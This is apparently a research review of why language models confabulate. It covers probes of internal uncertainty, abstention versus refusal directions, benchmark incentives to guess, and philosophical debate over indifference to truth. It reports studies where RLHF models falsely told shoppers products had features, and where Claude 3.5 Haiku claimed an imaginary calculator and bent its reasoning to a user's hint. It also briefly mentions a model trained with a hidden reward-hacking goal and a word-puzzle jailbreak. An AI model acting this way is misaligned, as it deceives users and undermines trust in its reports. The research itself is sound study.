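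The weight w determines how much the signal of unanswerability, u, affects the model's response. For an unanswerable question with a = 2 and u = 1, "Uppsala" scores 6 and "Sorry" scores 2 + w. If w is 0, u has no effect and the model answers. If w is 1, u makes abstaining somewhat more likely, but "Uppsala" still scores higher, by 6 to 3. If w is 5, "Sorry" scores higher, by 7 to 6.

A probe that reads u would be perfectly accurate in all three cases, because it does not depend on w. We therefore can't tell from the 97.4% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B whether the model ignores the information or uses it too weakly. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the margin distinguished the two kinds of question, so the information reaches the output, and those models are closer to the case where w is 1.

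Pretraining may teach models to recognise both familiar names and unanswerable questions because doing so helps them predict the text that follows. Consistent with this, Du and Hu found that base models already separated impossible from answerable mathematics questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.98.

### Do abstention and safety refusal share a direction?

Chat models also decline harmful requests, and earlier research traced much of this behaviour to a single direction in the residual stream. If a lack of knowledge activated the same direction, models could abstain using the refusal mechanism they acquired in safety training.

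The evidence conflicts on whether abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared the directions for safety refusal and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 across the layers. Removing the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while abstention changed little, from 82% to 88%. Du and Hu likewise found an average cosine similarity of 0.09 between safety refusal and their direction for impossible questions.

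Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A typical set might include a request for the phone number of a person who does not exist, a request for the phone number of a real private individual, and two similar requests that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activations on the answerable prompts from the average activations on the declined ones. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, measured at the layer where they were most alike.

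A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised abstentions, with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on abstentions recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal were easiest to tell apart in the last layers, where the difference between them corresponded to words such as "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals and "presently" for abstentions. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first moves towards declining in general and then adds the reason.

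Differences in method may account for much of the conflict. If the harmful requests and the unanswerable questions cover different topics, that difference can make the two directions look less alike than they are. Du and Hu also removed the main ways in which answerable questions vary before comparing directions. Without that step, the cosine averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. Son's matched prompts avoid the topic problem but may exaggerate the overlap, because their subjects include personal data, fraud and cybersecurity. A model might decline to find an invented person's phone number partly for privacy reasons.

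Aaliyan's removal test is the most direct evidence about behaviour. It shows that Llama 3.1 8B can abstain without the safety direction, but not what abstention depends on instead, since removing the abstention direction had only a weak effect. Son and colleagues instead added directions on prompts that the models normally answered. Adding either the safety or the abstention direction generally made the models decline more often, strongly in a Llama model with extra refusal training and only slightly in the equivalent Gemma model. Safety refusal and abstention may therefore share a mechanism that can produce either one, and abstention may also have a separate mechanism.

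## Does training teach models to guess despite their own uncertainty?

Training affects how strongly a signal of ignorance influences a model's answers. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing, as does rewarding answers that please the user immediately. Some developers have trained models to abstain when they lack an answer, and the chatbots of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they guess.

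### How training changes the link

In the simplified model that chooses between "Uppsala" and "Sorry", the outcome depends on how far "Sorry" is ahead:

lead of "Sorry" = b + wu

As before, u is the signal of ignorance and w is its weight. The term b covers everything else that makes the model more or less likely to abstain. The model abstains if the total is above zero.

If developers train the model on conversations in which the assistant abstains on exactly the questions this model cannot answer, the signal u predicts when to abstain, so training increases w. If the abstentions are unrelated to what the model knows, u does not help predict them, so training increases only b and the model becomes more cautious about every question.

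Training examples can also weaken the link. A model taught to state facts it did not learn in pretraining practices answering while its uncertainty, u, is high. According to Kalai and colleagues, earlier research found that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule therefore determines how b and w change.

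### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, and guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance is above zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts but still scores better on average than leaving the question blank. Under this rule, a model gains no points by abstaining, even if it can tell perfectly when it doesn't know the answer.

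A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, a guess is worth

p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

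If developers used these scores as rewards, training under ordinary grading would lower b until the simplified model never abstained, because guessing beats abstaining whatever the value of u. With a penalty of 3, a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average, while one with a 90% chance gains 0.6. To do well on both questions, the model must decline the first and answer the second, so training would increase w.

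Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply containing invented facts (5 or 6).

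They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage models from abstaining when their answers to the same question disagree. Four models answered each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, judged whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the average score when each question stated a 1-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Accuracy without the precaution | Accuracy with it | Penalised score without it | Penalised score with it |
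|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The precaution reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This is good evidence that the usual scores penalize caution. It is weaker evidence that the scores cause models to guess, because the researchers did not compare the same model trained under two scoring rules. They argue that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores. That argument is plausible but indirect.

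Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 and no precaution, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. The negative scores could also mean that the models' uncertainty had too little influence on whether they answered, since a model that registers a 30% chance of being right and answers anyway gets the same score as one that wrongly registers 90%.

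### One model with and without permission to guess

In the same research, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered, when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The researchers then told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure. It answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and left 1.5% unanswered.

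If GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the guesses it had been withholding were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave freely. It must therefore have been using some information about which questions it could answer, though perhaps mainly about how hard they were. One sentence in the prompt was enough to make it guess anyway, which produced more false answers.

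The older o4-mini rarely abstained even without the instruction to guess. It may have had no signal that it didn't know an answer, or training may have taught it to guess despite such a signal. An experiment that only encourages guessing cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A model that guesses in this way is like a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Her beliefs about what is true affect which answer she gives, but she answers however uncertain she is.

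### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), by Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao, found that standard reinforcement finetuning could make models decline unanswerable mathematics problems more than 80% less often. When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for recognising them, much of the abstention returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This is more direct evidence than the benchmark survey, because the researchers changed the training itself.

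*AbstentionBench* (2025) provides similar evidence. It tested models on 20 sets of questions, including unanswerable ones, and found that models with additional reasoning training were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Such training could explain the late, weak push towards abstention that Nguyen and colleagues found inside chat models, but they did not compare models before and after it.

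Reasoning training need not have this effect, since o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are both reasoning models but abstain at very different rates. The experiments also mostly use questions that nobody could answer as posed, so they are weaker evidence about questions whose answers a particular model has forgotten or never learned.

Post-training can also make a model's probabilities match its accuracy less closely. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers were correct about as often as its probabilities implied, but afterwards the match was worse. A developer who wanted the chat model to abstain below a certain probability would therefore have had to rely on less accurate probabilities.

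### The Bullshit Index

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether rewarding a model for satisfying its users weakens the connection between what it claims and what it internally treats as true. They measured this connection with a number they call the Bullshit Index:

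BI = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to it being true, and the model's claim is either "true" or "false". The average of p is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of p is σ, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The result, r, is the ordinary correlation between p and the model's claim. The index is near 0 when claims closely follow the model's belief and near 1 when they hardly depend on it.

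To estimate p, the researchers asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the same matter and recorded the probability of the first token of its reply. They used a second language model to classify what the first claimed in conversation.

Their main experiment used 1,200 scenarios from a simulated online shop. In each, a customer who could see only the prices wanted a product with a certain feature, and a chatbot had the product listings. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product's listing described the feature as present, described it as absent or did not mention it. They compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with versions trained through RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

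| Listing | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one scenario, a customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. The listings did not give the screen type for two of them, and before RLHF, Llama 2 7B told the customer so. After RLHF, it said these two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. The reward worked as designed, since more than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating. The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

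### Indifference, deception or a poor measure of belief?

Liang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing indifference to truth. They report that the models' beliefs changed much less than their claims, so the training had not simply confused them about the products. DeVilling would expect this effect from a reward that favours sounding reliable.

But some of the false claims look more like deception. When the listing showed that a feature was absent, the trained Llama 3 8B usually claimed it was present, even though it had the correct information. The index identifies lying only if claims systematically reverse beliefs, which would give a correlation near −1. A salesman who knows every answer and says "yes" to nearly every question would have a correlation near zero and score as indifferent, although many of his answers would be lies. The index also cannot show whether a model intends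 to mislead.

The index can rise even when a model's claims depend on its beliefs as strictly as before. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and claims that a statement is true whenever its probability is above 0.5. The index is then about 0.01. If training lowers this threshold to 0.25, the model also claims that the third statement is true, and the index rises to about 0.34. The model's beliefs still determine every claim, but it needs less confidence to make one. Such a change could produce a rise as large as the one that Liang's group measured, so we cannot tell from the index alone whether training lowered the model's standard of evidence or removed it.

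The measure of belief is imperfect too, because it relies on the model's multiple-choice answers, which RLHF can change along with its other outputs. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2's answers about its own knowledge were a poor guide to its internal features, so a probe on the activations would be a useful second measure.

The percentages in the table do not depend on the index, and they show that training greatly weakened the listing's effect on what the model claimed but did not remove it. After RLHF, Llama 3 8B was still 30 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent, so it was not completely indifferent to the truth by Frankfurt's strict standard. The experiment also rewarded only satisfaction, whereas most developers reward accuracy too. And a model that ignores a listing in its prompt may behave differently when it has to recall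 a fact from memory.

### Training models to abstain

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training stage meant to teach the model to decline questions when it did not know the answer. Meta took passages from the pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. The model answered each question several times without seeing the passage, and Llama 3 then graded the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta wrote a refusal with the model's help and used it as a training example. These examples paired refusals with facts that were in the training text but that the model could not recall.

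More recent research tries to choose such examples better. The simplest method labels a question "known" if the model answers it correctly and "unknown" if it does not, then trains the model to reply "I don't know" to the unknown questions. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these labels are misleading, because a lucky guess makes a question "known" and a correct answer in the wrong format can make it "unknown".

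They trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether a model would answer correctly. From the remaining questions, they kept only the quarter about which the probe was most certain, and trained the model to answer or abstain on those. The table compares the resulting version of Llama 3 8B with the original model prompted to abstain if uncertain. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the model answers questions it should abstain on or abstains on questions it should answer.

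| Questions | Answering score, prompt only | Answering score, trained | Abstaining score, prompt only | Abstaining score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.7 | 80.9 | 35.3 | 73.7 |
| Natural Questions | 61.4 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
| SciQ | 83.3 | 81.9 | 5.6 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 18.4 | 64.0 | 94.8 |

The training questions all came from TriviaQA, so the improvement on the other three sets shows that the model learned something more general than which trivia questions to decline. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the improvement came with fewer useful answers.

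Most of the improvement in abstention did not depend on the probe. The simplest method reached an abstaining score of 71.6 on TriviaQA, close to the new method's 73.7. Choosing clear cases mainly protected correct answers. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the answering score was 69.9 with the simplest method and 81.9 with the new one.

These results suggest that training can make a model act on a signal it already has, but they do not show that the signal is about truth. When Cheang and colleagues trained a similar Llama model to abstain, it learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people but still answered most of the questions that led to associated errors. An and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of error, so greater caution about unfamiliar subjects could explain much of the improvement they found.

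### A direction for making up facts

Training can also change how readily a model makes things up, even when it doesn't directly reward guessing. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), a project at Anthropic, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues instructed a model to make up facts in one set of conversations and to avoid doing so in another, then took the difference between its average activations in the two sets. Steering Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B along this direction made them invent more.

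The researchers then fine-tuned the models on flawed data, such as bad medical advice and wrong solutions to math problems. The further this training moved a model's activations along the direction, the more it made things up afterwards. Adding the direction to the activations during training reduced the change, apparently because the model no longer had to shift its weights that way to fit the data.

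This suggests that a general readiness to invent, like b in the simplified model, can change as a side effect of training on something else. But the researchers found the direction by telling models to fabricate, so it may partly represent following that instruction. Their experiments do not establish that the same direction causes confabulation in ordinary conversation.

### Why chatbots differ so much

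The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know an answer. Its benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), covers questions from major industries and academic fields, which models have to answer from memory. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

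In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are recent models from leading developers, so high capability does not determine how often a model guesses.

Models with equal knowledge can also differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama gave hallucinated answers for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama abstained on almost a third of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. Meta's factuality training may partly explain why Llama abstained more, although Google also trained Gemma 2 on examples of declining to answer.

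A model can have a low rate even if it can't tell which questions it would get wrong. Suppose two models would each get 50 of 100 questions right if they answered all of them. The first declines 40 of the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest, getting 50 right and 10 wrong. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. The second declines 80 questions at random and gets 10 right and 10 wrong. Its rate is 10/90, or 11%, which looks better even though it declined at random. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, would help to show that the second model does worse, because it rewards correct answers as well as penalising wrong ones.

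The rate also depends on instructions. For GPT-5-mini's published results on SimpleQA, the same formula gives 25% without the instruction to guess and 98% with it. This difference within a single model is larger than the range from Gemini 4 Argon to GPT-6.2 Astra. A high rate could therefore come from a poor internal signal, from a good signal that has little influence, or from training that set a low threshold for answering.

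Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a measure of how well a model chooses when to abstain, separate from how often it abstains. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. To estimate it, they first let the model decline questions, then make it answer the ones it declined. In the example above, the first model would score high and the second about zero.

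The Refusal Index measures whether a model declines the right questions. On SimpleQA, prompts that made models more or less cautious changed the benchmark's usual combined score by up to 70%, while the index was mostly much more stable. Across 16 models, the best predictor of a high index was model family, regardless of size. This would make sense if developers' training choices matter more than scale, but models in the same family also share data and design. The index doesn't show what inside a model makes it decline the right questions, so researchers still have to examine and change its activations to find out.

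## Does the evidence show that confabulation is a failed check?

Many models contain signals of what they know, and in some of them researchers have changed these signals and made the model abstain or guess. These findings support an argument against the view that language models are indifferent to truth:

1. Models have internal states that represent whether they know the answer to a question.
2. These states affect whether they answer.
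3. Many confabulations occur because such a state is wrong or because something overrules it.
4. If a process that responds to truth would normally have held an answer back, the model did not give that answer out of indifference to truth.
5. So many confabulations do not come from indifference to truth.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about how models work, and the tests of signal, target, use and policy bear on them directly. Most of the objections concern premise 4, which is a claim about what "indifference" means.

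### How well the evidence supports the premises

Models easily pass the test of signal. Nearly all the models studied have activations that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, or questions they will answer correctly from ones they won't. They do less well on the test of target. A count of Wikipedia page views predicted most of LLaMA-3-8B's errors about people almost as well as the best probe. When Kazei subtracted what could be predicted from the wording of the questions, only one of his three main models still had a strong signal of correctness. The evidence is therefore strong that models represent how familiar a subject is, but much weaker that they represent whether they know a particular answer.

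Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect whether a statement is reasonable, or whether experts widely believe it, because these properties mostly coincide with truth in the test sentences. They also point out that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. Later probes have done better. Some researchers now think that models represent truth along two directions, one that works for statements in general and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

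Premise 2, that these states affect whether models answer, is true of some chat models. In Che and Li's swaps at natural strength, the signal for an unknown name accounted for most of the difference in abstention in Llama 3.1 8B, but much less in Gemma 2 2B. Three of the four models Brzezinka tested never abstained.

Premise 3 is the weakest. The main example of a wrong signal is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers, but some of the measurements fit that explanation poorly. The clearest example of a signal being overruled is GPT-5-mini, which often abstained until the prompt told it to guess. Nguyen's group found models answering despite internal signs that they should not, but its questions were ones nobody could answer. No study has taken a large sample of a chat model's confabulations and counted how many have each cause. Failed checks do seem to happen, enough to refute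 the claim that all confabulation is indifference, but the claim that many confabulations are failed checks is so far a guess.

### Familiarity is not truth

A model that declines to discuss Tove Lindqvard, the invented botanist, because the name is unfamiliar may be filtering by familiarity without checking whether its answer is true. Such a filter would block a true answer about an unfamiliar person and let through a false one about Barack Obama.

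The best reply is that the two filters exist for different reasons. The columnist filters by fame because fame sells newspapers. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had consistently answered wrongly, so its habit of abstaining exists because it prevents false answers. Routledge, in his longer reply to the charge of bullshit, uses the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 theory that, roughly, a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. On this theory, the habit's function is to prevent false answers, even if it relies on familiarity.

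A standard example from the philosophy of mind shows how much this reply establishes. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a toad's visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects, a response that evolution preserved because it helped toads catch flies. A toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, and it would be odd to call it indifferent to food. But the philosopher Karen Neander holds that the toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects, not flies. By analogy, a model's signal may represent only familiarity, while its function is to keep the model from saying false things. The objection would then be right about what the signal represents, but truth could still affect whether the model answers.

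The reply depends on how developers trained the model. If they copied polite refusals from another chatbot without testing what their own model knew, the model would have learned to abstain because abstaining sounds right, and its abstentions would have a much weaker connection to truth.

A check on the answer itself would be less open to the objection. Lindsey and colleagues noticed features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that might be part of such a check. For example, just before the model wrote "Austin" as the capital of Texas, an active feature made "Austin" less likely. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and do not know why these features are so common.

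### The thermostat objection

A model could respond to signs of its own ignorance without caring about truth, just as a thermostat responds to cold without caring whether anyone is warm. If indifference means not caring, such a model would still be indifferent even if its check worked perfectly.

A speaker is indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, if a statement's being false does not count against making it. Experiments can test something close to this. A thermostat is not indifferent to temperature in this sense, because the temperature determines what it does. If its sensor sticks and the room freezes, an engineer will look for a fault rather than conclude that the thermostat is indifferent to temperature.

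This reply supports a more modest conclusion. A working check in a language model shows that truth has some influence on what the model asserts. Truth could have that influence even if the model had no aims at all, and the check is no evidence that the model is sincere in the way that confabulating patients are.

Goldstein and Levinstein face a similar worry that Roombas, the robot vacuum cleaners, may satisfy some philosophical conditions on mental representation to some degree. They answer that language models satisfy the conditions to a much higher degree. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited this internal board, the model changed its predicted moves to match. This is far more than a thermostat does,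 but being better informed does not make the model more caring, so someone who insists that a truth check requires caring will not find the difference relevant.

### Does the check belong only to the assistant?

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport only when it was answering in a chat. Perhaps the check belongs only to the assistant, a character that the model learned to play in post-training. If so, the assistant's caution would not show that the model itself is careful.

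Another of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies makes it plausible that training could attach a habit of abstaining to the assistant character. They examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training. A feature that represents those flaws was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, whatever the topic. Without the chat format, the same texts activated it only once. Training had attached the goal to the assistant character.

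However, the assistant's check seems to reuse parts that formed before chat training, since the features that Ferrando's group found in a base model also affected abstention in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety refusals developed in a similar way. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers are active mostly in ordinary text, and they feed into general "harmful request" features that are active mostly in chats.

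It also matters whether the base model or the chatbot is making the assertion, and users get their answers from the chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot built on it. On this division, the signal belongs to the model and the check belongs to the chatbot. The check can be part of the assistant character and still have failed when the assistant confabulates. But the same parameters may then have a check in one setting and none in another, so whether a model is indifferent to truth depends partly on how it is run.

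### Overruled or disregarded?

The chat models that answered unanswerable questions in Nguyen's study may resemble a newspaper editor who doubts every story from a certain source but prints them all anyway. After a few months, her doubts look less like a check that keeps failing and more like something she disregards.

The comparison depends on whether doubt ever affects the decision. For Frankfurt, a weak, easily overridden reason is still a reason, so the editor is indifferent only if stronger doubts would not have made her less likely to print. The models in Nguyen's study abstained far more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the signal had some influence and they do not fit that description. But in the models that never abstained in Brzezinka's test, the signal had no visible effect on the decision to answer, so "disregard" is a fair description.

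Showing that a signal was overruled does not make the model look much better. A person who realises she doesn't know the answer but gives one confidently anyway is paying attention to the truth and misrepresenting her grasp of it, which is closer to lying than to bullshitting. If models can be said to do anything like this, an overruled check would clear them of indifference to the truth but suggest something worse.

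It also matters what overrules the check. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as a word puzzle. Claude 3.5 Haiku started to answer, then began a new sentence with "However" and refused to continue. The analysis suggested that pressure to stay grammatical and consistent had kept the model going until a new sentence allowed it to refuse. If some confabulations continue for the same reason, the check has been delayed rather than disregarded. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that something similar happens when a model has begun a sentence that can only end in a number, but nobody has traced it in a confabulation.

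### The cosine of 23423

The best-known counterexample comes from the same paper as the Karpathy case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku math problems, had it write out its reasoning, and compared the written steps with attribution graphs of its internal computation.

For one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it working out the square root of 64, so its written reasoning accurately described the process. For another, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and then gave a value. The graph showed no sign of a calculation and suggested that the model was guessing. The researchers call this bullshitting "in the sense of Frankfurt", by which they mean making up an answer without regard for the truth.

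The researchers also tried a version in which the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, the model would have to multiply it by 5. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting a cosine of 0.8. The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755. Inhibiting the features for "4" and "5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On the square-root problem, it found the right answer whatever the user suggested.

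The researchers call the version with the hint motivated reasoning and reserve "bullshitting" for the one with the imaginary calculator. But the version with the hint is arguably better evidence of indifference to truth, because the model's answer followed the user's suggestion while the true cosine stayed the same. In the calculator case, the evidence is that the researchers looked for a calculation and didn't find one.

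Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method captures only part of what the model does, so they cannot rule out computations it missed. For example, the model might have used the fact that the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although these values make up only a tenth of the possible range. A guess based on this fact would be close to the truth more often than a number picked at random. The researchers also call their example of unfaithful reasoning somewhat artificial and say they had a clear idea beforehand of what they might find.

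More basically, every confabulation lacks the fact or calculation that would support it, including those that result from a failed check, so the missing calculation is not good evidence of indifference. To show that the cosine answer did not result from a failed check, researchers would need evidence that nothing in the model normally stops it from making up cosines. An attribution graph is poorly suited to this because it normally leaves out inactive features. If something had switched off a set of "can't answer" features just before the guess, the graph could look the same as if the model had no such features.

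The claim about the calculator best fits Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In a passage quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he writes that bullshit essentially misrepresents the speaker's "enterprise", not the facts. Unlike "Uppsala", a baseless answer about a botanist, "I used a calculator" is a false account of where an answer came from, and it makes the guess look like the result of a procedure. Frankfurt thinks the bullshitter intends this effect, but nobody has shown that the model did.

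If the researchers' reading is correct, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a check for questions about people but may have none for arithmetic it cannot do. The argument that confabulation is a failed check would then hold for some kinds of question, but not for confabulation as a whole.

### Evidence from behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that evidence from inside a model cannot establish what kind of state the model is in unless researchers also study its behaviour in many settings. Neuroscientists made the same complaint about research on brain circuits, and Friedman and Duede borrow their example of someone who studies an ostrich feather in isolation and so never discovers that birds fly.

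Their main worry is that probes cannot separate belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A builder who doubts a supplier's estimate may still accept it to plan the job. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. The same ambiguity affects research on abstention. The direction that made Gemma 3 27B abstain in Kumaran's experiments could represent low confidence that an answer is true or reluctance to act on it.

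To separate the two, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes independently, and some existing experiments come close. Kadavath's group varied the evidence by adding a relevant article to the prompt, and Kumaran's group varied how confident GPT-4o had to be before answering. Together, their results suggest that models form an estimate that responds to evidence and apply a threshold that responds to instructions. But the results come from different models, and Kadavath's group had specifically trained theirs to make such estimates.

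Friedman and Duede also call for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Much of the steering research does not meet this standard, because it relies on unnaturally strong changes. Che and Li's swaps are a more severe test, and the features Ferrando's group identified mostly failed it.

Friedman and Duede recommend a purely behavioural sign of confabulation, an unusually rich narrative, as a reason to look more closely at an answer. Research that Duede co-wrote found that hallucinated answers read measurably more like stories. One example is ChatGPT's tale of John Major falling into a pond at a garden party. The method doesn't help with a one-word answer such as "Uppsala", and it can't show whether a check failed, since a model with a failed check and a model with no check can produce the same story. Behaviour can show how often a model holds back, but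 researchers have to look inside the model to find out why it didn't hold back on a particular occasion.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about the internal evidence. They consider five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation, such as carrying information about the world and affecting what the system does, and conclude that language models meet all of them. They do not conclude that models have beliefs and desires, because that would also require stable dispositions to act, and small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have a psychology.

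A check on truth is partly a disposition of this kind, because it has to hold back unsupported answers in a range of situations. GPT-5-mini held them back until it was given a one-sentence instruction to guess. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways of dealing with such instability, with different implications here. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own goals. The GPT-5-mini that abstains would then have a check, and the one told to guess would be a different agent that has set the check aside.

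The other is to look for one stable goal behind the varying behaviour, such as pleasing the user. The model would then abstain or guess depending on what the user seems to want, and truth would matter only as a means of pleasing them, much as it does for Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator. A model could therefore pass the tests of signal and use and still resemble a bullshitter in its overall aims, if it has any.

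Goldstein and Levinstein also raise the possibility that genuine belief requires a model to tag sentences as true or false and use the tag to decide what to write. They have no full answer to whether models do this. Several chat models use the familiarity of a name in a similar way, but there is much less evidence that a model uses a signal about the truth of its own answer this way.

### Four kinds of confabulation

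Confabulations can come about in at least four ways, and the word "indifferent" does not fit them all equally well.

- **The check misfires.** The model lacks the answer, but a signal wrongly indicates that it has one. This is how Anthropic's researchers explain the Karpathy error.
- **The check passes a familiar falsehood.** The model has a strong association with the subject and gives it as the answer, as with "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. Recall really is strong, so a check that measures familiarity or strength of recall has nothing to detect.
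- **Something overrules the check.** The signal correctly indicates that the model lacks the answer, but an instruction to guess or a general push towards answering outweighs it.
- **There is no check.** No signal of ignorance affects whether the model answers this kind of question. The models that wrote about every invented athlete belong here, and the cosine answer may too.

The table shows whether each kind counts as indifference to truth, or as bullshit in the sense that depends on it, under three definitions.

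| Kind of confabulation | Frankfurt | Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check misfires | No | Yes | Yes, on a strict reading |
| The check passes a familiar falsehood | No, if weak recall would have led to abstention | Yes | Unclear |
| Something overrules the check | No, if the signal usually has some weight | Yes | No, if the signal was about the answer itself |
| There is no check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

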